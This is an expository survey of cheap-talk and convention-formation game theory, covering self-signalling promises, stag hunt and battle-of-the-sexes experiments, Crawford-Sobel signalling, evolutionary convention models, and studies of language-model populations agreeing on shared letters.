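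Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge whether Roberto should believe Susan. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. Her remark passes both tests. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want Roberto at Eatery 2, and if she expects him there, she wants to be there too.

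In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. Suppose Susan and Roberto run a business together. If both work hard they get 7 each, and if both slack they get 6 each. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, so her promise to work hard isn't self-signalling. It isn't self-committing either, because she earns more by slacking even if he believes her.

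### When both players want to decide

In the battle of the sexes, each player's announcement passes both tests, but the two announcements may conflict. Suppose the prizes are 3 and 1. Players who randomise separately each insist on their own favourite three-quarters of the time, so

probability of a match = 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8.

Each earns 0.75 on average, which is less than the smaller prize.

If only one player can speak, an announcement helps the players coordinate, because the listener does best to go along with it even though the speaker gets the larger prize. Isoni and colleagues report that in Cooper and colleagues' 1993 experiment, a non-binding message from one player raised the share of games in which both coordinated on that player's preferred outcome from 19 to 96 per cent. Having that player choose first, without showing the other player the choice, raised the share only to 62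 per cent, so the message did more than make one player conspicuous.

Farrell studied what happens when both players can speak. His example, which has much the same payoffs, was two firms that might enter a market with room for only one. Both players announce their intended choices simultaneously, in one or more rounds. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that players in this model take the first pair of announcements that fit together as the literal truth and ignore all others. If no pair fits, they randomise as if nobody had spoken.

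With one round, let *q* be the probability that each player announces their own favourite. A player who does so gets 3 if the partner gives way, and otherwise falls back on an average of 0.75. A player who announces the partner's favourite gets 1 if the partner insists, and otherwise 0.75. Players are willing to randomise between the two announcements only if both earn the same:

3(1 − *q*) + 0.75*q* = *q* + 0.75(1 − *q*).

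This gives *q* = 0.9, so the announcements are compatible only 18 per cent of the time. In the other 82 per cent of cases, the players randomise and match three times in eight. Overall, they coordinate about 49 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation gives the results for more rounds.

| Rounds of announcements | Chance that a player insists in the first round | Chance of a match | Average earnings of each player |
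|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| One | 90% | 48.8% | 0.975 |
| Two | 98.8% | Just under 50% | Just under 1 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Approaches 50% | Approaches 1 |

A second round of talk adds very little, because players who know they will have another chance to agree insist more firmly in the first. In this model, even a small conflict of interest prevents players from always matching. With prizes of 1.1 and 1, unlimited talk would raise the chance of a match to about 95 per cent.

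In the experiments Crawford surveys, people playing a battle of the sexes matched 41 per cent of the time without messages and 55 per cent after one round of simultaneous announcements. Several rounds raised this to 63 per cent. Crawford considers these rates very close to predictions based on Farrell's work, although several rounds helped people rather more than they do in the table. One-way messages were still far better, with people matching 95 per cent of the time.

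Farrell and Rabin cite a proof by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect to earn at least what they would get from the other's favourite match. At worst, a player can give up and say "You choose." This is why average earnings in the table approach 1.

In principle, two players could use words to toss a coin. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they say the same word, they both choose the first player's favourite outcome, and otherwise the second player's. Neither can influence the odds as long as the other picks a word at random. They would always coordinate, and if the player who gets their favourite earns 3 and the other earns 1, each would earn 2 on average. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would play this way, and expect each player to argue for their own favourite instead. When it is unclear who controls the conversation, they think a rigid social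 convention may work better than talk.

A suggestion from outside the game also avoids a contest between players over who chooses the equilibrium. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players who couldn't talk to each other all received the same non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggestion was one of three equally good and fair equilibria, players coordinated 98 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without a suggestion. Suggestions of inefficient equilibria succeeded only 17 to 25 per cent of the time, and suggestions of unfair ones 16 per cent. Making an equilibrium conspicuous to everyone was therefore usually not enough to get players to choose it when they could see a better or fairer one.

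### A promise that proves nothing

In a stag hunt, both players prefer the same equilibrium, so talk might seem certain to help. Aumann argued in 1990 that it need not, using these payoffs:

| | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbit** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Farrell and Rabin call the hunters Artemis and Calliope. If Artemis plans to hunt stag, she wants Calliope to hunt stag too, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because without competition for the rabbits she gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore say "I'll hunt stag" in either case. Calliope already knew that Artemis wanted her to hunt stag, so she learns nothing from the message that helps her predict what Artemis will do.

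Artemis's promise is self-committing, since she would keep it if she expected Calliope to believe it, but it isn't self-signalling. Calliope also has a lot to lose, so she should hunt stag only if she thinks the probability that Artemis will do so is above 7/8.

Harsanyi accepted Aumann's argument, though he had earlier given payoff dominance priority over risk dominance in his theory with Selten. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes him as writing in 1995 that he now favoured risk dominance alone.

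Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that Aumann's argument has force, but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag. One reason is that a player may speak before she has decided what to do. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag and then chooses. If she thinks Calliope believed her, her best choice is to hunt stag. Calliope can work this out, so she has some reason to believe Artemis. Farrell had made this point in 1988. He found Aumann's argument compelling if players choose their action before their message, but much less clear if they choose their action afterwards.

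Both views are consistent, because keeping such promises is an equilibrium if hunters expect each other to keep them, and so is ignoring them if hunters expect that instead. The players still face the original problem of equilibrium selection, but talk may have changed what they expect.

Farrell and Rabin find the same structure in price-fixing. Suppose one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices, and that each go back to normal production if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because the proposing firm would like its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat itself. The law forbids such talk, which competition authorities could ignore if it never worked. Farrell and Rabin think that common sense and experimental evidence generally support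 the law.

### Do people keep such promises?

In 1992, Cooper and colleagues tested the effect of messages in a stag hunt where players had no reason to lie. A player who made the safe choice got 800 points whatever the partner did. If both players took the risk, they got 1,000 each, but a player who took it alone got nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs who couldn't send messages never reached the better equilibrium. Pairs reached it 53 per cent of the time when one player could announce a choice, and 90 per cent when both could.

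Two-way talk worked better in the stag hunt, and one-way talk worked better in the battle of the sexes. Crawford attributes the difference to what the players need from messages. In a battle of the sexes, they need a message that favours one equilibrium over the other, and if both players speak, their messages may cancel each other out. In a stag hunt, they already agree on which equilibrium is better, but each needs reassurance that the other will take the risk.

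*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument by changing the payoffs of the safe choice. The risky choice always gave both players 1,000 points each if they both made it, and gave nothing to a player who made it alone. Students at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner. Before choosing, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ...".

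| Safe player's payoff if the partner is safe / takes the risk | Intention to take the risk announced | Agreements to take the risk | Agreements that both players kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 800 (no reason to lie) | 86% | 148 | 137 (93%) |
| 700 / 900 (reason to lie) | 81% | 130 | 32 (25%) |
| 900 / 700 (reason to be honest) | About half | 25 | 18 (72%) |

When players had a reason to lie, they made the same promise nearly as often as when they had none, but both players in a pair kept it only a quarter of the time. Talk raised the share of pairs reaching the better equilibrium from 2 to 70 per cent in the game with no reason to lie, and from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the game with one. In the game with a reason to lie, talk also raised the share of pairs who failed to match at all from 27 to 47 per cent, because some players trusted a promise that their partner broke.

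The two games differ slightly in risk as well as in the players' incentive to be honest. A player should take the risk if the partner is more than 80 per cent likely to do so in the first game, and more than 87.5 per cent likely in the second. This gap probably explains little of the difference in how people behaved when they could talk, since they behaved much the same in both games when they couldn't.

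In the third game, players had every reason to be honest, and talk helped them settle on an equilibrium, but often it was the worse one. Many announced the safe choice, and pairs who agreed on it kept the agreement 21 times out of 22. Clark and colleagues calculate that announcing the safe choice was the more profitable strategy, given how the other players behaved. The safe equilibrium paid 900, so players had little to gain by trying for 1,000.

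Charness got a much more favourable result in Barcelona. In his stag hunts, each player got 90 if both took the risk and 70 if both played safe. If only one took the risk, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other got 80. One player in each pair filled in a slip saying "I intend to play" A or B, where B was the risky choice. In one treatment this player chose an action before filling in the slip, as Farrell had proposed. In another, the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

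| Treatment | Senders who announced B | Senders who kept that promise | Pairs in which both chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When senders wrote their message first, they nearly always kept their promise, and the results barely changed when a player who took the risk alone stood to lose more. It is unlikely that senders simply felt bound by what they had written, because in the prisoner's dilemma they promised to cooperate almost as readily and then broke the promise nine times out of ten.

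Having players choose before writing their messages made the results much less predictable. Charness divided the players into groups of six. Of the six groups that used this reversed order, two almost always took the risk, two soon stopped taking it and two remained mixed. On the strictest statistical test, their results differed significantly from those with the normal order, but not from those without messages. Other tests suggest that even these messages helped a little. In theory, the order shouldn't matter, because the receiver sees the same message at the same point and never sees the sender's action. Charness suggests that receivers notice the sender's motive to lie more readily when they know the sender has already chosen.

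To find out why his results differed from those in Manchester, Charness had 24 people play the Manchester game that gave players a reason to lie, using one-way written messages. Both players took the risk 84 per cent of the time. The results may have differed because two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret than one, because people trust handwriting more than a computer screen, or because students in Barcelona expected more honesty from each other. Charness could not separate these explanations. Together, the two experiments support Aumann's claim that such a promise does not prove intention, but they contradict his conclusion that it has no effect.

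### How much can a biased speaker reveal?

An announcement about a private fact raises a different problem, because saying something cannot make it true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something that matters to both players, and a receiver who doesn't know it must choose an action after hearing the sender's message.

Suppose the job applicant Sally has an ability *t*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Only she knows it. The firm chooses the level *y* of her job, with more pay and harder work at higher levels. The firm wants the level to equal her ability, while Sally wants it slightly higher, at *t* + *b*. The number *b* is her bias, and both players know it. Each loses the square of the distance from their ideal:

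firm's loss = (*y* − *t*)²,  Sally's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)².

Sally can't credibly report her exact ability. If the firm believed the number she reported, she would add *b* to it. If the firm subtracted *b* to correct for this, she would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this is a reason to ignore her altogether only if her message must have a precise meaning.

Crawford and Sobel showed that she can still communicate through vague messages. In equilibrium, she divides the range of abilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains hers. If the firm learns that her ability lies between *a* and *c*, its best choice is the midpoint, (*a* + *c*)/2.

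The cut-offs between intervals must make honesty worthwhile. A Sally whose ability is exactly at a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise people slightly to one side of it would send the wrong one. Call three successive cut-offs *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂. At *a*₁, Sally's ideal level is *a*₁ + *b*, and she is indifferent if this is halfway between the two midpoints:

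*a*₁ + *b* = ½[(*a*₀ + *a*₁)/2 + (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*a*₂ − *a*₁ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals, the lengths must add up to 1, so the lowest has length

1/*N* − 2*b*(*N* − 1).

This must be greater than zero, which means that *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

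With a bias of 1/20, the number of messages *N* must satisfy *N*(*N* − 1) < 10. At most three messages are possible, because 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 3 = 12. The lowest of the three intervals has length 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13, and the others are 0.2 and 0.4 longer, so the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

| Messages | Cut-offs | Job levels | Firm's average loss | Sally's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
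| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Vagueness works because it makes small exaggerations impossible. If Sally's ability is 0.30, she would like a job at level 0.35. The middle message gets her a job at 0.30, and the top message gets her one at 0.73, which is far too demanding. The top interval is the longest because people are always tempted to claim more ability than they have, so the top message has to cover a wide range of abilities before people just below that range prefer not to send it.

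Talk about private facts depends on shared interests, because a smaller bias allows more precise messages. With a bias of 1/100, Sally can send up to seven distinct messages, but with a bias of 1/10 she can send only two. At 1/4 or above, nothing she says can inform the firm.

Sally is worse off because she cannot prove what she says. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, the firm's loss would be zero and hers would be *b*², or 0.0025, compared with 0.018 in the best equilibrium. She would gladly give up every chance to exaggerate if the firm could be sure she had done so.

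### Why talk needs focal points of its own

All three rows of the table are equilibria of the same game. The row with a single message is the babbling equilibrium. It always exists because if the firm ignores Sally's messages, she has no reason to make them informative, and the firm then loses nothing by ignoring them.

The players also need to agree on what the words mean. Farrell and Rabin observe that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or even "low" to mean "high", provided the firm understood. An American in Greece can misunderstand the Greek word for "yes" because it sounds rather like "no". Any of these codes leads to the same result if both players use it, so choosing between them is a pure coordination game.

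Players who want to use talk to coordinate must therefore first coordinate on what the messages mean. The usual ways of ranking equilibria don't help much, because they use payoffs, and the choice of message doesn't directly affect payoffs. Crawford points out that standard theory also treats a common language as irrelevant, since it changes neither the payoffs nor which equilibria are possible. The theory treats labels the same way. A theorist who insisted on symmetry would recommend babbling, since nothing in the payoffs links any word to any fact.

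Literal meaning solves this problem the way a salient label does. Both players know what "my ability is high" ordinarily means, and each expects the other to start from there. Farrell and Rabin describe listeners as taking the usual meaning first and then asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. They assume that listeners always understand a message but may not believe it. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens (2013) model understanding and belief as separate steps. The receiver first decodes the words, using language as a shared convention, and then decides whether to believe them. When some messages are credible, this sharply reduces the number of plausible equilibria. The model does not explain how the words acquired their meanings, which is a question about conventions.

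Players don't always have reason to settle on the equilibrium that reveals the most. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing. If the firm hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and the firm gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong task, she gets 1 and the firm gets −2. If it hires her as a manager who picks the task herself, each gets 3.

In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the right task and the firm hires her to do it. But she would do better to say "I won't tell you before you hire me." The firm would then have an even chance of picking the right task, for an average payoff of 1.5, so it would prefer to make her a manager. The revealing equilibrium holds only if the firm interprets her refusal as naming a task, which no English speaker would do.

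In 1993, Farrell formalised this reasoning in a test called neologism-proofness. An equilibrium fails the test if a sender could depart from it by claiming to belong to a certain group, and all members of that group, but no one else, would gain from being believed. The receiver should then believe the claim. Crawford notes that the test often gives precise and plausible predictions but sometimes rejects every equilibrium.

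*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a simpler condition for Crawford and Sobel's model. In the equilibrium selected, the sender with the lowest ability must not wish that the receiver knew it. With a bias of 1/20, a Sally of ability 0 would like a job at level 0.05. If the firm knew her ability, it would put her at 0. She prefers that to the 0.50 she gets from babbling or the 0.20 she gets with two messages. With three messages she gets 0.07, which is closer to her ideal than 0, so only the three-message equilibrium meets the condition. Chen and colleagues show that, under a common technical assumption, the condition always selects the equilibrium with the most messages. Their justifications include that lying may slightly lower the sender's payoff and that a few players may not be strategic at all.

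Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach a single equilibrium under the same assumption by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are never worth using. They also show that players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour will reach it. The players must use monotonic strategies, which rules out codes in which "low" means "high". This restriction is reasonable, but it assumes part of what literal meaning provides in real conversation.

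### Do people reveal more than they should?

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that messages carry less information when the two players' preferences are further apart. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji found some support for this in experiments, which Crawford surveys.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), a study of messages between language models, cites four studies of people, published between 2006 and 2022, in which senders communicated more than theory predicts. If Sally did the same, the firm could learn more from her message than which of three intervals she was in. Some receivers trust biased messages too much, while others discount useful ones too heavily.

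Talk can even help bargainers exceed a proven limit on their gains from trade. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an object, no procedure can always achieve every worthwhile sale if both follow their own interests. Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman let people talk before trading, in writing or face to face, and the traders captured more of the possible gains than the theoretical maximum. Crawford reports the researchers' conclusion that talk may not really be cheap, even when it is anonymous. Farrell and Rabin take the result as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

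Crawford also describes an experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal in which three people each knew privately what it would cost them to contribute to a shared project. They announced their intentions once, then decided whether to contribute. Those with low costs had a reason to hide them so that the others would contribute instead. Talk still helped the groups get the right number of contributions, and had some success in getting them from the people with the lowest costs.

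An aversion to lying would explain these findings, but it can't be very strong, because many of Charness's senders broke their promises in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a weak aversion may be enough. If receivers know that a few senders are always honest, they have a reason to pay attention to every message, and a strategic sender has to take that into account when choosing hers. Chen and colleagues use similar reasoning to rule out babbling.

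### When the talking has to stop

Schelling argued that focal points matter even when players can bargain openly. His argument, which Isoni and colleagues restate, applies when there is a fixed deadline. Just before the deadline, there is no time left for a reply, so each side must decide without knowing what the other will decide, as it would if they could not communicate.

Suppose two people can talk for ten minutes before they play Schelling's game, in which each separately claims a share of $100. Both know that if they haven't agreed by then, each will claim $50. A player who is offered $40 in the ninth minute can refuse, wait and get $50. The other player knows this and has no reason to hold out for $60. By the same reasoning, neither should accept less than $50 at any earlier point. The split that would stand out if they couldn't talk therefore also determines what they agree on when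 they can.

Alvin Roth and his colleagues studied bargaining with free communication and a time limit. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. With prizes of $20 and $5, an equal split gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while giving 20 tickets to the player with the larger prize and 80 to the other gives them $4 each. When players knew only their own prizes, they usually split the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, they often agreed on a split that equalised their expected winnings. When the player with the smaller prize didn't know the other's prize, the two tended to split the tickets equally.

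Crawford concludes from Roth's experiments that talk mainly focused the players' beliefs on the one or two standards of fairness they could apply using their shared information. Beyond that, it mainly let players reveal private information relevant to those standards when it suited them. The players could have discussed any of 101 ways to divide the tickets, but they treated very few as serious proposals.

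Schelling's argument depends on the players knowing in advance what they would choose in silence, and talking first can change that choice. In his puzzle of the five letters, the players chose in silence, but R stood out because one of them had just proposed it.

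## How does repeated play turn a choice into a convention?

People who face the same problem again can repeat what worked last time, because that option now stands out even if it otherwise looks like all the others. A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, such as driving on the left. A single match by chance can start a convention, even between players who had no shared labels.

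### Two options, then three

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied how two players with identical preferences should play the same coordination game repeatedly. At first the players have no shared way to tell the options apart, so they have to treat them all alike. They can treat two options differently only after earlier rounds have distinguished them.

With two options, each player starts by choosing at random, and they match half the time. After a match, each can repeat the winning choice. After a mismatch, each player can distinguish the option they chose from the one their partner chose, but they will mismatch again if both stay or both switch. Exactly one of them has to switch, and nothing in their history shows which, so they have to keep choosing at random until they match.

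With three options, two players match in the first round only one time in three. But a mismatch leaves exactly one option that neither player chose, so both can choose it in the second round and be certain to match.

| | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by round 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Matched by round 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Matched by round 3 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Average number of failed rounds | 1 | 2/3 |

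With five options, a first mismatch leaves three that nobody has tried. The players could now choose at random between the two they have used, which gives them an even chance of matching in each round and an average of one more failure. Or they could choose at random among the three untried options. This succeeds only one time in three, but a failure leaves one untried option that both can choose in the next round, so the average is only two-thirds of a failure. Players who care enough about later rounds should accept the lower chance of matching now. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players sometimes begin with a choice that has a lower payoff than another whatever the partner does, because they hope to create a useful precedent.

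In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey tested the two-option case with people. Each player had two platforms, and a joint project could succeed only if the two players' platforms were compatible. In each round, players could set a probability of switching instead of deciding outright whether to switch. When projects on compatible platforms always succeeded, players who knew they were mismatched switched about as often as the theory predicts, and less often when switching cost more. Players who had found a match nearly always stayed. Those who left a match tended to have lower scores on a reasoning test, and leaving became rarer with experience.

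Players coordinated more slowly when even compatible platforms sometimes failed by chance. After several failures in a row, some players left a match they knew was good. Once one player had left a working match, the two players' histories were no longer identical, and some pairs seem to have used that difference to decide who should do what.

A partner's earlier move can also provide a cue in a game that is new to both players. In *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, Blume and Gneezy (2010) asked pairs to pick the same sector of a disc with two black sectors and three white ones. Each player saw the disc rotated at random and possibly flipped over. Only one sector can be identified however the disc is turned or flipped. When the black sectors are apart, it is the white one between them. Some people missed this and failed to match even their own earlier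 choice. But players picked the unique sector more often when they knew that their partner had turned down another payoff to play. Choosing to play made most sense for somebody who had spotted that sector, so the partner's decision was a clue to which sector to pick.

### What counts as doing the same again?

After matching on one of two options, the players could keep choosing it or alternate between the two. Either plan works if both players follow it, but if one repeats and the other alternates, they fail to match in the next round. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) concludes that a precedent is not enough unless the players already share a convention for continuing it. This problem does not arise with three options, because the two unused options are still indistinguishable after a match, so only repetition guarantees another.

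In repeated battle-of-the-sexes games, people often learn to take turns, so each gets their favourite outcome half the time. When both players like every match equally, repeating the same match is a much more obvious way to continue than alternating, and Ballard and Boosey's players had little trouble doing so. They relied on repetition being a focal way to continue, as well as on a focal option.

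More experience doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. In one of Goyal and Janssen's examples, a player's partner goes right in every round. The player is convinced that the partner will eventually switch to left for good, and in each round thinks the switch has probably come. The player therefore keeps going left, and they never match. No finite run of observations contradicts the player's belief. A player who starts out thinking the partner might always go right does learn to go right, but Goyal and Janssen see no purely rational ground for starting with one belief rather than the other.

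Players may also describe their past choices differently. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and both step to their left, which for one of them is the side with the windows. In the next corridor, that person could repeat "left" or "the window side", which may now be different sides. Goyal and Janssen make the same point with two invented languages. Each player repeats the same action as described in their own language, but the two actions don't match, and each player can accuse the other of having changed.

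### How signals acquire meaning

History can also settle what messages mean. In *Convention*, Lewis described the simplest case, now called a Lewis signalling game. His example comes from the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and he hangs lanterns in a church tower for Paul Revere, who has to warn the countryside. Both men succeed only if Revere prepares for the right route. If the two routes are equally likely, their chances of success are as follows:

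| Sexton's signal | Revere reads one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere ignores the lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| One for sea, two for land | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always the same number | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom right cell is a babbling equilibrium. Lewis thought the men could settle on one of the two perfect codes by agreement or precedent, and that each would then have a reason to keep to it.

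The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether players could arrive at a code without language or foresight. In *Signals* (2010), he describes players who learn by simple reinforcement. In a version with the sexton and Revere, the sexton has an urn for each route, containing one ball marked "one lantern" and another marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each route. Each man draws a ball from the relevant urn, follows its marking and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn he drew from.

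Suppose the troops come by land, the sexton draws "one lantern" and Revere draws "land". Each man's urn now holds two balls for the successful choice and one for the other. The next time troops come by land, the sexton will hang one lantern with probability 2/3, and if he does, Revere will read it correctly with probability 2/3. Their overall chance of success has risen only from 50 to 51.4 per cent. But Revere now leans towards reading one lantern as "land", so when the troops come by sea, one lantern works only a third of the time, while two lanterns still work half the time. The sexton will therefore tend to collect more balls for two lanterns in his "sea" urn, so that signal starts to acquire a meaning too.

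Skyrms and three colleagues proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, this process leads to one of the perfect codes with probability 1. The result doesn't extend to every signalling game. If the troops nearly always came by sea, Revere could do well by ignoring the lanterns, and the men might never develop a code. With three or more states, players can get stuck using one signal for two of the states.

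### Which convention does a population choose?

When many people play with changing partners, a convention can spread from one pair to the next. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) and Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) model populations of players who don't reason about each other. Young's players choose the best response to a random sample of recent choices, while those in the model by Kandori and colleagues respond to the current mix of choices in the whole population. In both models, players occasionally choose something else, by mistake or as an experiment.

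A population that had settled on one equilibrium would stay there forever if no one made mistakes, but rare mistakes eventually move it to another. In both models, when the game has two players and two options, the population spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, because leaving that one takes more mistakes.

In a group of 30 people playing the stag hunt from the first section, hunting stag is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the others do so. When everyone is hunting stag, about 10 players must switch to hare by mistake in the same round before hare becomes the best response for the rest, whereas moving the group from hare to stag takes about 20 such mistakes. If each player makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, 10 simultaneous mistakes happen about once in four trillion rounds, and 20 are about 10²⁰ times rarer. In the long run, the group therefore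 hunts hare almost all the time, although everyone would be better off hunting stag.

Four trillion rounds is far too long to matter to any real group. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can be much faster if people play only with their neighbours. Suppose the 30 hunters stand in a circle and two who are side by side switch to hare. Each of them now has two neighbours, one of whom hunts hare. That half is more than the third needed to make hare the better choice, so both keep hunting hare. The hunters next to them face the same mix and switch too, and hare hunting spreads round the circle.

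People in experiments play for a few dozen rounds at most, so their starting beliefs matter more than rare mistakes. Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, sought to explain experiments in which the equilibrium people reached varied systematically with group size and the payoff rule. In his model, the chance of each outcome depends on how much the players' beliefs differ and on how they learn from each round.

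In heads-or-tails, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because half the population would have to switch to move it from either convention to the other. The evolutionary models therefore favour neither. A population settles on heads because of early accidents, and an identical population could just as well settle on tails.

### Language models that agree on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models form conventions in the same way. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from a population of 24 copies of one model. Each agent picked one of ten letters, shown in random order. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers included each agent's last five interactions in its prompt, but didn't tell it that it belonged to a group or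 that its partners changed.

The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and populations of every model settled on a single letter. All except the populations of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed. The success rates closely followed the naming game, a simple mathematical model in which a speaker picks a word from memory. If the listener knows the word, both forget all their other words. If not, the listener learns it.

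The naming game gives every letter the same chance of winning, but the language models favoured some letters over others. Prior salience explains part of this bias. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A before they had any history, and the population always settled on A. The result with Q and M was more surprising. Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but most populations of each model settled on the same one. The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 agent chose M after different histories.

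| What the agent remembered | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Both chose M | 99% |
| It chose Q, its partner chose M | 95% |
| It chose M, its partner chose Q | Under 1% |
| It chose M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |
| It chose Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |

Agents nearly always repeated a choice that had succeeded, and after a failure they copied their partner's last choice. Copying would work poorly for a fixed pair, because both agents would switch and fail to match again. It works better when partners change, because an agent learns which letter others are using.

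The last two rows show where the bias came from. Their figures add up to about 140 per cent. These histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would choose M in one as often as Q in the other, and the figures would add up to 100 per cent. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time on average, and further play increased this lead.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias that can arise without individual bias, which is true of agents with no history. But a single agent given the right history would show the bias too, so a more thorough test of individuals could have detected it. Ashery and colleagues found similar biases when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings, which makes it less likely that the result depends on Q and M in particular.

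### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Once a population had settled on Q or M, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other letter. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change a group's convention. With language models, the size of the minority needed depended heavily on the model and on which letter the population was using.

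The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent, for the weaker convention among Llama 3 agents, to 67 per cent, for the stronger convention among Llama 2 agents. In a population of 48, 2 per cent is a single agent, and 67 per cent is no longer a minority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. These thresholds are not fully comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions instead of five. The thresholds also depend on how long the researchers waited, since for most models they counted a convention as overturned only if it changed within 30 rounds.

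The evolutionary models would predict equal thresholds for Q and M, because both letters had the same payoff. The difference in thresholds must come from how agents responded to the letters themselves. All four language models date from 2023 or 2024. Each population contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents that favour different letters have to agree.

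### Mistakes that keep talk useful

In the evolutionary models, mistakes move a population from one convention to another. They can also stop it from getting stuck in mutual defection. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 players on several kinds of network in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*. Before each game, a player could send a costless signal or stay silent. Players then chose whether to give up some of their own payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, not a coordination game. Players tended to copy neighbours who did well, and occasionally picked a new strategy at random.

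On networks where players had about four neighbours each, cooperation was highest when roughly one update in a thousand was random. The populations went through a cycle:

1. Silent players who never give are common.
2. Players who signal, and give only to others who signal, form clusters and do well.
3. Players who signal and give to everyone replace some of them, because unconditional strategies avoid a small cost that the model attaches to more complicated reasoning.
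4. Silent players who give only to other silent players exploit the unconditional givers.
5. Silent players who never give exploit them in turn, and the cycle starts again.

The players in steps 2 and 4 use opposite codes. For one group the signal marks a partner worth helping, and for the other silence does. The rules did not assign either meaning, although the penalty for reasoning does not affect signals and silence in quite the same way. With too little randomness, the population stayed in the first step for long periods, and with too much, clusters broke up before they could grow.

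The benefit of randomness depended on the network. When anyone could meet anyone, talk did not sustain cooperation and randomness barely helped. When a few players had very many connections, cooperation was already high and randomness reduced it.

### The first meeting

Repeated play doesn't improve the players' first choice. Haller and Crawford's players still match only one time in *n* in the first round, and Skyrms's players start with a signal that has no meaning. Players can do better in the first round only if they already share labels, as the agents did when they all chose A.

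A convention can even make a first meeting worse if the players come from different populations. If one lantern means land in the sexton's town but sea in Revere's, Revere will prepare for the wrong route every time and would do better to ignore the lanterns and guess.

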